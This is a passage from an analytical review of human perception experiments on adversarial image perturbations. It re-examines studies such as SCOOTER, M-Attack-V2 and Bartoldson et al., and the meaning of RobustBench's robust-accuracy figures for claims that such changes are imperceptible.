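Göpfert and colleagues' design is one of the strongest because it included identical pairs. They used 80 ImageNet photographs to attack the classifier Inception V3 with two methods. The standard iterative attack spreads changes over the whole picture, while their own version changes only regions where nearby grey values vary widely, such as foliage or busy patterns. Each participant judged 80 identical pairs, 80 pairs with the standard attack and 80 with the restricted one.

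Participants almost always called identical pairs identical. They called the standard attack's pairs identical less than half the time, and the hidden attack's pairs more than half the time. The difference between the two attacks was very large compared with the variation among participants. This is good evidence that moving a perturbation into busy regions makes it much harder to see.

The researchers concluded that people do not perceive the hidden attack's images as different from their originals. They based this partly on testing whether participants called those pairs identical more than 50% of the time, the rate they assumed for random answers. But when participants saw no difference, they said "identical" almost every time, so the rate to compare with is nearly 100%.

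In the last of their five tests, Göpfert and colleagues also compared the hidden attack's pairs with truly identical pairs. Participants called the attack's pairs identical significantly less often, so they must have noticed some of the changes. This contradicts the paper's conclusion.

Participants may be able to detect a perturbation even if they call most of the altered pairs identical. Suppose, as an invented example, that they call 2% of identical pairs different and 20% of the hidden attack's pairs different. Then 80% of the altered images pass as identical, but d′ is 1.2.

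For the standard attack, participants called more than half of the altered pairs different. If they called no more than 5% of identical pairs different, d′ must be above 1.6. That result doesn't apply directly to a budget of 8/255, because the attack had no effective limit. It kept adding changes of about one step until the classifier assigned 99% confidence to a wrong label chosen in advance, which takes more change than just causing a misclassification.

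### Tasks that measure something else

In the second test in the M-Attack-V2 paper, participants had to pick out half of 40 images, all of them altered, so the results don't measure detection, but they do rank the attacks and can suggest how far apart they are. If participants used one cut-off for the whole set, AnyAttack's images gave an impression of tampering about 1.5 standard deviations stronger than M-Attack-V2's (z(0.84) − z(0.32) = 1.46). Adding M-Attack-V2's d′ of 1.85 from the first test at the same limit would put AnyAttack at about 3.3, which is close to perfect detection. This is only a rough guide because the sum mixes two groups of participants.

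The paper also concludes that M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 are equally hard to see, because the difference between their selection rates, 30% and 32%, is small. A test with ten people judging ten images from each attack is too small to establish that, since the selection rates varied between participants by 8 to 10 points.

In other experiments, such as the one by Sharif and colleagues, people are asked what the picture shows, which tests whether the perturbation preserves the label. Early researchers working on handwritten digits concluded from similar evidence that people cannot perceive the changes, because they still read the digits correctly when an attack had changed up to about 14% of the pixels. But correct reading shows only that the digit was still recognizable, and people may have noticed the changes.

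### Sensitivity at 4, 8 and 16 steps

With these corrections, the experiments agree with one another better than their published conclusions do. The table gives approximate d′ values, with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in the bottom row for comparison.

| Study | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | at least 0.7 | at least 1.5 | – |
| Shah and colleagues | at least 0.3 | at least 1.0 | at least 1.8 |
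| Face-protection study | 0 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 2.2 |
| M-Attack-V2 paper | – | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.5 | 1.5 | – |

Only the M-Attack-V2 and Laidlaw rows come directly from measured hit and false-alarm rates. The others depend on the assumptions above, and the tasks differ, so a gap of a few tenths between rows is not meaningful.

Every study in the table contradicts the claim that people cannot see changes of 8 steps, and changes of 16 steps are even easier to see. The evidence at 4 steps is mixed, but people probably have small to moderate sensitivity to these changes. At 1 or 2 steps, people usually report seeing no change.

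These are averages over images and people, and none of the five studies in the table reports sensitivity image by image.

### Why the thresholds differ

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues seem to be the exception. Workers hardly detected some attacks at a limit of 12, although other studies found that people could detect changes of 8 steps. The paper doesn't state which norm the limit applies to or on which scale, though values from 10 to 50 suggest the largest change to any pixel value, in steps out of 255. If so, the likeliest explanation is that the limit says little about how much the attacks actually changed. These are their results at a limit of 16:

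| Attack | Attacks that worked | Average L2 size | Group label correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 80% | 4.4 | 55% |
| Bandits | 98% | 5.8 | 60% |
| NES | 96% | 5.4 | 64% |
| Square | 96% | 11.6 | 95% |

Square uses its full budget on every image, while the other three stop as soon as the face-recognition system makes a mistake. When the researchers raised the limit for NES to 50, its average L2 reached 9.1 and the group label was right for 82% of faces. The larger total change probably explains much of Square's visibility. It can't explain all of it, because Square's score was 71% at a limit of 12 but 60% at 14, where its changes were larger. The researchers found that DSSIM, a dissimilarity score based on SSIM, rose almost in step with average L2, and suggested that reporting both adds little, since neither fully captured what people saw.

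The visibility of a perturbation depends on the arrangement of the changes as well as their size. Göpfert and colleagues observe that attacks leave visible structures in very uniform regions, and that people who have seen a number of examples quickly learn to recognise patterns typical of the network under attack. Their own hidden attack still left faint marks around strong edges. Participants in an experiment with many altered images may improve with practice, so the results may overstate what someone would notice in the first one they see.

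Some pictures hide changes better than others. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues found that attacks on face images seemed easier to see when the lighting was bright and a lot of skin was visible, since skin has little texture. Bird photographs often have blurred backgrounds, which also lack texture, so noise would stand out there too. That might help explain why Redgrave and Czajka's participants did so well. The M-Attack-V2 study used more varied photographs. Nobody has tested the same attack on all of these collections, so this explanation remains a guess.

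A more serious gap is that none of the six experiments used 32×32-pixel images, so their results at 8/255 do not apply directly to CIFAR-10, the dataset for which that budget is most common. How visible the noise is in such small images depends heavily on how much the screen enlarges them.

The size of the change an attacker needs also depends on the classifier. Redgrave and Czajka trained one network on adversarial images using the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on bird photographs was 35% when they were clean and 28% at 1/255, where the accuracy of the same type of network without such training fell almost to zero. Reducing the first network's accuracy below 5% required 8/255. Göpfert and colleagues likewise warn that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to work reliably on a robust network. Experiments that attack an undefended classifier may therefore underestimate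 how visible attacks on a defended one would be.

Instructions affect what people look for and how readily they report it. Redgrave and Czajka showed participants examples altered at 8/255 and 1/255 to make clear that some changes are hard to see. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues showed a single example at a limit of 50, several times larger than most of the changes their workers had to judge. Someone who expects noise that heavy may pass over a faint grain. This would lower both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and readers can't distinguish such caution from poor visibility if they have only one combined accuracy. The share of altered images may also affect reporting, because participants who find that most pictures look odd may more readily call the next one altered.

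In four of the six experiments, people could compare the altered image with a clean version. Three showed both at once, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw the clean bird at some point in the same session. This may partly explain why the M-Attack-V2 participants, who judged images individually, did worse at 8 steps than Redgrave and Czajka's. But the two studies also differ in pictures, attacks, instructions and the share of altered images, and no experiment has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

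## Human studies of attacks without a norm budget

Researchers who use a norm budget can at least cite a number when they call a perturbation small, but unrestricted attacks have no such number. Recolouring a car from red to blue produces a very large L∞ norm, although the photograph may look ordinary. An image generated from scratch has no clean original to subtract, so there is no perturbation to measure. Claims that such images look genuine, or still show the right object, therefore depend wholly on what people see in them.

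### Generated digits against enlarged budgets

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained a generative network to draw handwritten digits of a requested class, then searched its inputs for drawings that a classifier got wrong. Researchers who add faint noise to a labelled image assume that the label still holds, but a drawing requested as a 3 might not look like a 3. Song, Shu and colleagues therefore had five online workers label each drawing and took the majority vote. They attacked two classifiers with certified defences, one developed by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wang. Such defences guarantee that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the classifier's answer. The majority vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the drawings made against one classifier and 88.8% of those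 made against the other.

An attacker could also beat these defences with a norm-bounded attack by using perturbations larger than 0.1, the size up to which the defences are guaranteed. Song and colleagues raised the L∞ budget until the ordinary attack succeeded about as often as theirs, which took 0.31 on the 0–1 scale (79 steps out of 255) for one classifier and 0.2 (51 steps) for the other. They then paired altered images with random digits from the original collection and asked workers to pick out the altered one, which guessing would get right 50% of the time.

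| Defence | Norm-bounded attack, enlarged budget | Digits generated from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 92.9% (budget 0.31) | 76.8% |
| Kolter and Wang | 87.6% (budget 0.2) | 78.2% |

This is a true forced choice, so the scores convert to sensitivity (d′). It was about 2.1 and 1.6 for the norm-bounded images, and about 1.0 and 1.1 for the generated ones. The generated digits were less conspicuous, but workers still picked them out more than three-quarters of the time. Comparing the attacks at equal success rates is a strength of the design, since an attack that is hard to see but rarely works is of little use. The experiment has no control with generated digits that were not chosen to fool a classifier, so the 77% may be due more to flaws in the generator than to the attack.

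*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) includes that kind of control for pictures of scenes and objects. Workers called 74.7% of ordinary generated pictures real, compared with 74.3% and 70.8% for two kinds of adversarial ones. The attack therefore made generated pictures only slightly easier to recognize as fake. But the control pictures were also generated, and adversarial pictures can look as real as a poor generator's ordinary output without looking like photographs.

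The way researchers score such tests can also make an attack look harder to detect than it is. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), workers picked the image they thought most likely to be generated out of ten, and the paper reports how often they missed adversarial images. If one image in ten is generated, workers who guess will miss it 90% of the time, so a miss rate of 70% would mean they caught it three times as often as chance.

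### Two colourings of one photograph

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) introduced two attacks that start from a real photograph. cAdv recolours parts of it, and tAdv alters its texture. In the user study, 598 workers saw an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and chose the realistic one. They chose the altered version 47.6% of the time for cAdv and 43.3% for tAdv, and the researchers concluded that workers had a hard time telling the altered photographs from the originals.

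If workers were guessing and their judgements were independent, the score from at least 6,000 judgements per attack should fall within about 1.3 percentage points of 50%. The judgements aren't quite independent, because at least ten workers judged each pair, but the tAdv score probably reflects a small, real ability to spot the altered version. It is less clear whether the cAdv score does.

The cAdv score is also weak evidence about whether people could see a difference. As with the recoloured wall, they may see the difference clearly without knowing which version is the original. A score near 50% supports the claim that the recolouring is plausible, which is what an attacker needs when nobody has the original to compare.

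### How SCOOTER tests an attack

*How Real Is Real?* (2024), an extended abstract, proposed a standard human test for unrestricted attacks because its survey of existing methods had found too few human evaluations. Fazlija and colleagues carried out the proposal in 2025 as SCOOTER. They reviewed earlier papers and found that many did not evaluate image quality at all, while others relied on automated scores. Several used human raters but typically left out details needed to judge the results, such as how the researchers chose the sample size, whom they screened out or whether they checked that participants were paying attention.

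Their own participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, and had to use a desktop or laptop computer. Each person went through three stages:

- A colour-vision test with five images, in which a single mistake led to exclusion.
- An explanation of common alterations, followed by six pairs of one real and one modified photograph. Participants had to find the modified one in at least five pairs. The researchers had made these modifications by hand in a photo editor, so that nobody learned the traces of a particular attack.
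- The main task, with 50 real photographs, 50 images altered by one attack and six attention checks, in random order.

Participants rated every image on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Of the six attention checks, three were grossly distorted pictures that an attentive person would call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a certain answer. The study excluded anyone who failed two of these checks. Across six attacks, 346 participants gave 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of altered ones.

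The study tested single-image detection. Participants saw images drawn at random from a pool of 2,966 ImageNet photographs and might never see both the original and modified versions of the same picture. But they were alert, because the study's title asked how good they were at detecting modified images and correct answers raised their leaderboard rank.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

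Most experiments test for a difference by calculating how likely data at least as extreme as theirs would be if there were no difference. Researchers report a significant difference if that probability (the p-value) is below 5%. A non-significant result does not show that an attack is imperceptible, because a study with few participants rarely finds a significant difference, even if people can see the perturbation. Counting such results as evidence of imperceptibility would favor the weakest experiments.

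An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the other side. Fazlija and colleagues use the "two one-sided tests" procedure, which works as follows:

1. Choose a margin. Here, average ratings of real and altered images count as equivalent if they differ by less than 0.2 points.
2. Estimate the gap, the average rating of real images minus that of altered ones, and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from study to study. They use a statistical model that allows for generous and harsh raters and for photographs that look odd to begin with.
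3. Assume that real images are rated at least 0.2 points higher, and test whether the data rule this out. This is the upper-bound test.
4. Assume that altered images are rated at least 0.2 points higher, and test whether the data rule that out too. This is the lower-bound test.
5. Declare equivalence only if both p-values are below 5%.

The last step amounts to asking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. Some invented results show how the two approaches differ:

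| Gap | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.19 to 0.79 | no | no |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.17 | yes | yes |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.09 | no | yes |

The study in the top row is too imprecise to support any conclusion, including that the perturbations are invisible. In the middle row, people rate the altered images slightly lower, but the difference is smaller than the margin.

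### Six attacks, and a seventh

None of the six attacks came close to equivalence. They targeted a classifier trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255. The table gives the share of photographs on which each attack succeeded, and participants rated only the successes.

| Attack | What it does to the picture | Success | Real images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | sharpens edges and deforms backgrounds, using a diffusion model | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
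| ACA | regenerates the picture with a diffusion model, often in a more abstract form | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | shifts hue and saturation | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | alters background edges and textures, using a diffusion model | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | recolours regions with a colouring network | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | recolours regions from a library of realistic colours | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

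The altered images' rating can mislead when read alone. SemAdv's images score slightly better than ACA's, but people who judged ACA's images also grew more suspicious of the real ones, so the gap between real and altered images is smaller for ACA. The same happened with AdvPP. Participants in the ACA and AdvPP studies spent more than 8 seconds on each image, compared with about 6 in the others.

The upper-bound p-value was 1.000 for all six attacks. This is the probability of measuring a gap no larger than the observed one if the true gap were exactly 0.2, and it is so high because the observed gaps were 5 to 14 times that size. It is not the probability that the images are visibly altered. Failing an equivalence test does not prove visibility by itself either, since a study with five participants would usually fail it even for a perfect attack. But such a study would typically produce a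 p-value below 0.5, not 1.000. With a p-value that close to 1, the reverse test would have rejected the hypothesis that the gap was at most 0.2, with a p-value below 0.001.

The lower-bound p-values were below 10^−22, but they only rule out that people found the altered images much more real than the unaltered ones, so they don't show that the changes were imperceptible.

Dividing the gaps by the spread of individual ratings, about 1.2 points over all six studies, gives a very rough estimate of sensitivity. For AdvPP, d′ is about 0.9, equivalent to 74% correct in a forced choice, which is close to the M-Attack-V2 result for norm-bounded changes of 8 steps. For cAdv, whose spread Fazlija and colleagues report separately, d′ is about 2.5, or 96% correct. Ratings on a five-point scale with many answers at one end don't follow a bell curve, so these figures show only that the least and most visible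 attacks differed greatly in visibility.

The researchers had expected the diffusion-based attacks to do best, because diffusion models can produce very realistic pictures. Two of them had the smallest gaps, but SemAdv, the simplest of the six attacks, did better than DiffAttack. The researchers also conclude that an attack's success against the classifier doesn't correlate with how hard it is to see. In their table, however, the more successful attacks tended to be more visible, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between success and gap. Six attacks are too few to establish a trade-off, but the results fit a trade-off better than no relationship.

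In a seventh study, 50 people rated an attack that tries to find the smallest change needed to fool networks it cannot access. The gap was 1.01, slightly smaller than AdvPP's, and the attack also failed the equivalence test. It fooled the classifier on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

### Automated judges

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so SCOOTER also tested whether a cheaper method would work. It first combined eight automated scores, most of which compare the set of altered images with the set of real ones. The combined score ranked NCF, the most visible attack, as the best and AdvPP and ACA as the worst.

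A researcher who trusted the combined ranking would have chosen the wrong attack, though part of this reversal may come from how many images each attack produced. NCF succeeded on more than 2,700 photographs, so its altered collection contains nearly the same scenes as the real one, while AdvPP succeeded on only 241. The Fréchet distance, one of the scores, is known to come out worse for small collections, and it gave AdvPP the worst value and NCF the best.

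Scores that compare each altered image with its own original did little better. TOPIQ, the best of them, had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, but 0.27 for DiffAttack, 0.14 for ACA, 0.10 for AdvPP and slightly below zero for cAdv. The ratings are noisy, which limits how well any score could match them. NCF's 1,839 rated images, for example, received fewer than two ratings each on average. But AdvPP's images received about ten each, and TOPIQ's scores still had almost no correlation with those ratings.

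The group also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate each picture on the same scale, with instructions based on those for participants. Rating the images from an attack that succeeded on every photograph would cost about $5. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real images positively. It rated 95% of NCF's images negatively, along with around 90% of those from cAdv, SemAdv and DiffAttack, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

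GPT-4o flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images, but it flagged at most about 4% of real ones, which gives a d′ of at least 1.2. It could tell many of the AdvPP images from real ones but was cautious about flagging them. Fazlija and colleagues recommend it only as a preliminary screen, which seems right. If it flags most of an attack's images, the researcher can skip the expensive human study, but if it doesn't, that is no evidence that people would miss the changes. The study covered no other model, and newer ones may well behave differently.

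### Objections to the SCOOTER results

The most important objection is the choice of classifier. The six attacks had to fool a network trained to resist small perturbations, which probably required larger changes, as it does for norm-bounded attacks. The colour changes from NCF and cAdv were stronger in the SCOOTER images than in the examples printed in the papers that introduced those attacks. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the earlier researchers may have picked flattering examples or that the robust network may have forced heavier changes, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

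The group found almost no relationship between how genuine an image looked and how well it fooled four ordinary networks. But all the images had already been made to beat the robust network, so nobody knows how visible the same attacks would be if they had stopped as soon as an ordinary network made a mistake. This may partly explain why people could barely pick out cAdv's images in its inventors' study but found them obvious here. People here were also trained in what to look for, had no three-second limit, and were asked whether images had been modified rather than whether they looked real, all of which would tend to make the images easier to spot.

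I think the robust network is still the better choice for a claim about security, because an attacker who faces an undefended classifier can use tiny norm-bounded changes without recolouring anything. But the results don't measure how visible each attack must be.

The margin of 0.2 can also be criticized because it is based on how much groups of raters disagree about real images, which doesn't show how large a gap an inspector would miss. For each of the first three attacks, the researchers simulated 50 million groups of 50 people drawn from the actual participants and compared the groups' average ratings of real images. In the widest case, these ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 around an average of 0.92, so the researchers set the margin at about the largest deviation. That range would change with the size of the groups. The choice of margin hardly matters for these seven attacks, since the smallest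 gap is five times the margin, but it would matter a great deal for an attack with a gap of 0.3.

The real photographs may also have made the task easier. The researchers chose pictures that the classifier recognised with high confidence and removed those with watermarks, filters or visible noise. Many genuine pictures among ordinary uploads have such flaws, so altered ones would stand out less there.

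The screening may admit only people who are good at spotting altered images. The cAdv study also admitted seven people who had found only four of the six modified images. Including them barely changed the average ratings, which moved from −1.67 to −1.65 for altered images and from 0.92 to 0.89 for real ones. However, ratings from seven people can't rule out a larger effect among people who did worse in the screening.

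### Naturalness ratings in newer papers

Researchers who propose new attacks continue to run smaller studies of their own. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, used a generative network to add cracks, rust and peeling paint to pictures of traffic signs until a classifier misread them. They showed 32 people a real sign and three altered ones and asked how realistic each looked, from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings:

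| Image | Naturalness |
|---|---|
| Real sign | 4.17 |
| Adversarial wear and tear | 3.66 |
| Laser beam on the sign | 2.17 |
| Shadow on the sign | 1.66 |

Irshad and colleagues describe their images as closely matching the realism of real signs. Their statistical test, which had a p-value of about 10^−15, shows that the four kinds of image did not all get the same ratings. This was hardly in doubt given how badly the laser and shadow images did, and the test doesn't measure whether the worn signs match the real ones. Ratings for those two differ by 0.51 points. Steps on this scale are the same size as SCOOTER's, so that gap is already too large to pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, however many people took part. The gap is less than half of AdvPP's, but the comparison is unfair to AdvPP. Participants here had not been trained to look for alterations, and they saw the worn signs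 next to much cruder fakes, which probably made the worn signs look better.

Other studies ask people only what an image shows. *NatADiff* (2025), whose attack generates images with a diffusion model, reports that 22 people looked at 60 randomly selected images and saw the intended object in 91% of cases, the object the classifier was meant to see in 7%, and neither in 2%. This is decent evidence that the attack preserves labels, but it doesn't show whether people would have taken the images for photographs. The paper adds that an attacker could discard the failures before using the images. An attacker could also discard images with visible flaws, so an average rating over all the generated images would overstate how easily people would spot the ones that get used.

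## What a leaderboard's robust accuracy says about invisible changes

The leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Although adversarial perturbations are often described as imperceptible, this figure does not support the claim that invisible changes can fool the classifier on about a quarter of images, or the claim that they cannot fool it on the rest.

### How the leaderboard produces its figure

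Croce and colleagues test submitted classifiers themselves, instead of copying results from papers. They apply the CIFAR-10 budgets to CIFAR-100 as well, a collection of images of the same size in 100 categories. They run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, in this order:

- projected gradient descent with step sizes that adjust automatically, using the standard training loss;
- the same search with a different loss, which stays the same if a network multiplies all its outputs by a constant;
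- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square, which makes random changes and sees only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients.

The four attacks run in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Robust accuracy is the share of images that none of them breaks. Testing one CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor, and results from four random seeds differed by only about 0.02 percentage points.

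The procedure is therefore repeatable, but its result is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues give an example in which the gap was large. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Giving Square 30 random starts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square fools the classifier on noticeably more images than the gradient-based attacks do, because this suggests that the gradients are misleading. The leaderboard also excludes classifiers that have no useful gradients, behave randomly or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because such designs often make attacks harder without making the classifier more robust.

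RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has measured for each classifier. In April 2026 this figure decided first place on CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. The figures below are for an L∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, second place (MeanSparse) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
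| CIFAR-100, first place | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, second place (MeanSparse) | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network that removes small variations in the network's features. It would rank first in both tables if they used AutoAttack results alone. But an attack that replaces the operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients lowered each score by more than two points.

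Scores have risen substantially since 2021, when the best networks reached 66.56% on CIFAR-10 and 36.88% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the best score rose from 38.14% in 2021 to almost 60% by mid-2024.

### What the maintainers claim about the budgets

Croce and colleagues explain their budgets in one sentence, citing thresholds "established in the literature" and chosen so that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the budget. They claim that the changes preserve the label, which is the weakest of the four claims people make with the word "imperceptible". Earlier papers had adopted the L∞ budgets without testing whether people could see the changes.

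The leaderboard also ranks classifiers on "common corruptions" such as noise and blur, which resemble ordinary damage to images. Croce and colleagues write that, unlike norm-bounded perturbations, these corruptions "are not imperceptible". This implies the stronger claim that norm-bounded perturbations are imperceptible, but they cite no detection experiment for it. Their reference list includes the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues, whose participants often noticed changes of 8 steps, but they cite it for its threat model and its defence against unseen attacks.

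AutoAttack would produce the same scores without the aside. The FAQ on the RobustBench site contains no claim about what people can see. The site marks entries whose developers used a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9 steps, instead of 8. A tenth of a step makes no practical difference to a viewer, but it matters in a ranking where neighbouring scores may differ by a few hundredths of a point.

On ImageNet, classifiers may resize and crop photographs differently, and Croce and colleagues apply the 4/255 limit to whatever image enters the network. They justify this by noting that L∞ limits each value separately, so the number of values doesn't matter. That is a good reason to treat the classifiers alike, but the rule doesn't account for the possibility that people find noise of 4 steps easier to see at some resolutions than at others.

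### When the figure is a floor or a ceiling

The link between robust accuracy and invisible changes depends on how two sets of images overlap. Let B be all the altered versions of a clean image within the budget, and let V be all the altered versions that people cannot tell from the clean one side by side. B depends only on the norm and the budget, while V depends on the viewers, the screen and the viewing time. Suppose those viewing conditions are fixed.

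Let R(B) be the share of test images for which the classifier correctly labels every version in B, and let R(V) be the same share for V. R(B) is the true robust accuracy, and R(V) is the relevant figure for invisible changes.

Suppose first that V lies inside B for every image, so that no invisible change exceeds the budget. A classifier that is right on all of B is also right on all of V, so R(V) is at least R(B). But the leaderboard figure is only an upper bound on R(B), so R(V) could be lower than the figure. If the figure is 74%, for example, R(B) could be 70% and R(V) 71%. A lower bound on R(V) requires a figure based on certified guarantees.

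Suppose instead that B lies inside V, so that people cannot see any change within the budget. Every failure within the budget is a failure on an invisible change, so R(V) is at most R(B). The leaderboard figure is at least R(B), so it is also an upper bound on R(V), and this bound needs no certificate.

| For every test image | What follows | Figure that provides the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every invisible change is within the budget | R(V) is at least R(B) | certified accuracy, as a floor |
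| Every change within the budget is invisible | R(V) is at most R(B) | accuracy under attack, as a ceiling |
| Neither | no general bound | none |

The thresholds that Sen and colleagues measured in the arrow-key experiment show that neither condition holds in general at 8 steps. Changing a box in the cat image by 9 to 34 steps gives versions that are in V but outside B, and adding fast-gradient noise of 4 to 8 steps to the panda image gives versions that are in B but outside V.

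Lowering the budget to 4/255, as on the ImageNet leaderboard, makes the first failure worse because B excludes even more invisible boxes. It nearly fixes the second failure for the panda, whose threshold is right at the new limit. But changes of at most 4 steps can still make a word written across a plain grey sky emit about 15% more light than its background, which is enough to read it.

Sen and colleagues call the two kinds of mismatch type I and type II errors. They consider type I errors dangerous because a defender never prepares for invisible changes outside the budget. They think type II errors waste effort on "fictitious threats", changes that an inspector would catch. That second judgement applies only if somebody inspects the images, since otherwise a visible change that fools the classifier is as much of a threat as an invisible one.

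R(B) still gives a useful upper bound on R(V) if B lies inside V for most of the test images. If it does so for a share s of them, R(V) can exceed R(B) by at most 1 − s, because any extra successes must come from the remaining images. With s at 95%, a leaderboard figure of 74% would imply that R(V) is at most 79%. But s is probably close to zero at 8/255, because B lies inside V only if every possible change within the budget is invisible, including a faint tint over the whole picture.

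Researchers can get a ceiling more easily from the altered images that the attack actually produced. If an attack finds a perturbation that fools the classifier and people cannot see that particular perturbation, the classifier fails on an invisible change, whatever else the budget allows. The leading CIFAR-10 classifier labels 9,368 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, and 7,371 survive AutoAttack, so the attack broke 1,997. The ceiling depends on how many of those 1,997 perturbations are invisible:

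| Invisible perturbations among the 1,997 | Ceiling for R(V) |
|---|---|
| all | 73.7% |
| half | 83.7% |
| none | 93.7% |

A detection experiment on these images could show which row is closest to the truth, but the experiments that measured sensitivity at 8/255 used larger images. The floor is even less informative because V extends beyond B, so 73.71% is compatible with any value of R(V) from zero up to the ceiling.

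### People who labelled the leader's failures

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who developed the leading classifier, showed people the images that fooled it and asked what the pictures showed, not whether anyone could see a change. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), introduces its subject as robustness to "imperceptible perturbations", but reports that many of the perturbations made people misidentify the object.

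The research team saved the 2,629 test images that the classifier got wrong under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members assigned each attacked image one of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for its clean version. GPT-4 served as a fourth judge, labelling only the attacked images.

The three people's average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, assuming people would correctly label all 7,371 images the classifier got right. This implies that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. GPT-4 labelled 44% of them correctly.

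The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 1,902 passed and 727 failed. In 39% of the failures, or about 280 pictures, most of the judges chose the same wrong label as the classifier. The researchers call these pictures deceptive, because the attack had added features of another animal or object. The other failures were ambiguous, with no clear object.

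This result matters for the leaderboard in two ways. First, the maintainers chose the budget so that the correct label should stay the same, but at 8/255 it changes for some images. Second, if people see a horse in the clean picture and a dog in the attacked one, they can tell the two apart, so the attacked picture is in B but outside V. This is the most direct evidence available that the CIFAR-10 budget includes visible changes to CIFAR-10 images.

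The study is small, and parts of it overstate the effect of the attack. The sorting rule uses only the judges' answers about the attacked pictures, so it also counts a picture as invalid if it was already unclear before the attack. Some pictures may have been, since the classifier mislabelled 632 of the 2,629 without any attack. People made mistakes on the clean versions too. They labelled about 89% of them correctly if "25% lower" means 25 percentage points, or about 85% if it means a quarter lower. Errors they would have made without the attack therefore account for roughly 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points between 90.46% and a perfect score. The judges always saw the attacked version first, so they were getting a second look at each picture when they labelled the clean one.

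Other features of the study understate the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues counted people as correct on the 7,371 pictures they never saw. AutoAttack optimizes its perturbations to fool a network, so an attack aimed at people might mislead them more often. The researchers point out that their estimate doesn't show how people would do under such an attack. Like a leaderboard score, the 90% figure could fall under a stronger attack.

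They also arrived at a limit near 90% without human judges, by training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolating the results. In their main formula, the loss never falls below 0.48 even with unlimited training on perfect data. Their conversion from loss to accuracy,

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss,

turns this into about 90%. A second formula that they fitted has a minimum loss of 0.52, which gives about 87%. The agreement with the human estimate is suggestive, but the extrapolation goes far beyond any network they trained. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024.

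A perfect score at 8/255 would therefore be a strange goal, because the classifier would have to keep labeling a picture a horse after the attack had made people see a dog. The best possible score for a classifier that labels images as people do is below 100%, but the human study is too small to establish how far below.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid pictures from the test. This raises their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The classifier's score could only go up, because it had got every removed picture wrong. Another classifier would face different perturbations, which might make different pictures invalid, so a fair ranking would need new human judgements for each entry. The corrected score also doesn't measure robustness to invisible changes, because many of the 1,902 valid pictures that the classifier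 still gets wrong may be visibly altered but recognisable.

The problem may grow as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work on larger photographs, which found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. An attacker who cannot fool a network with meaningless noise has to change what the picture appears to show. Two leaderboard entries tested with the same perturbation budget may therefore fail on changes that look quite different to people.

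### How other benchmarks choose the size of a change

Some benchmarks avoid a fixed budget by measuring how much change an attack needs. Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021), in *ROBIC*, object that most benchmarks set their budgets "arbitrarily". The same objection applies to the inherited 16-step limit in the M-Attack-V2 tests on vision-language models. Maho and colleagues compare their own benchmark, RoBIC, with several others:

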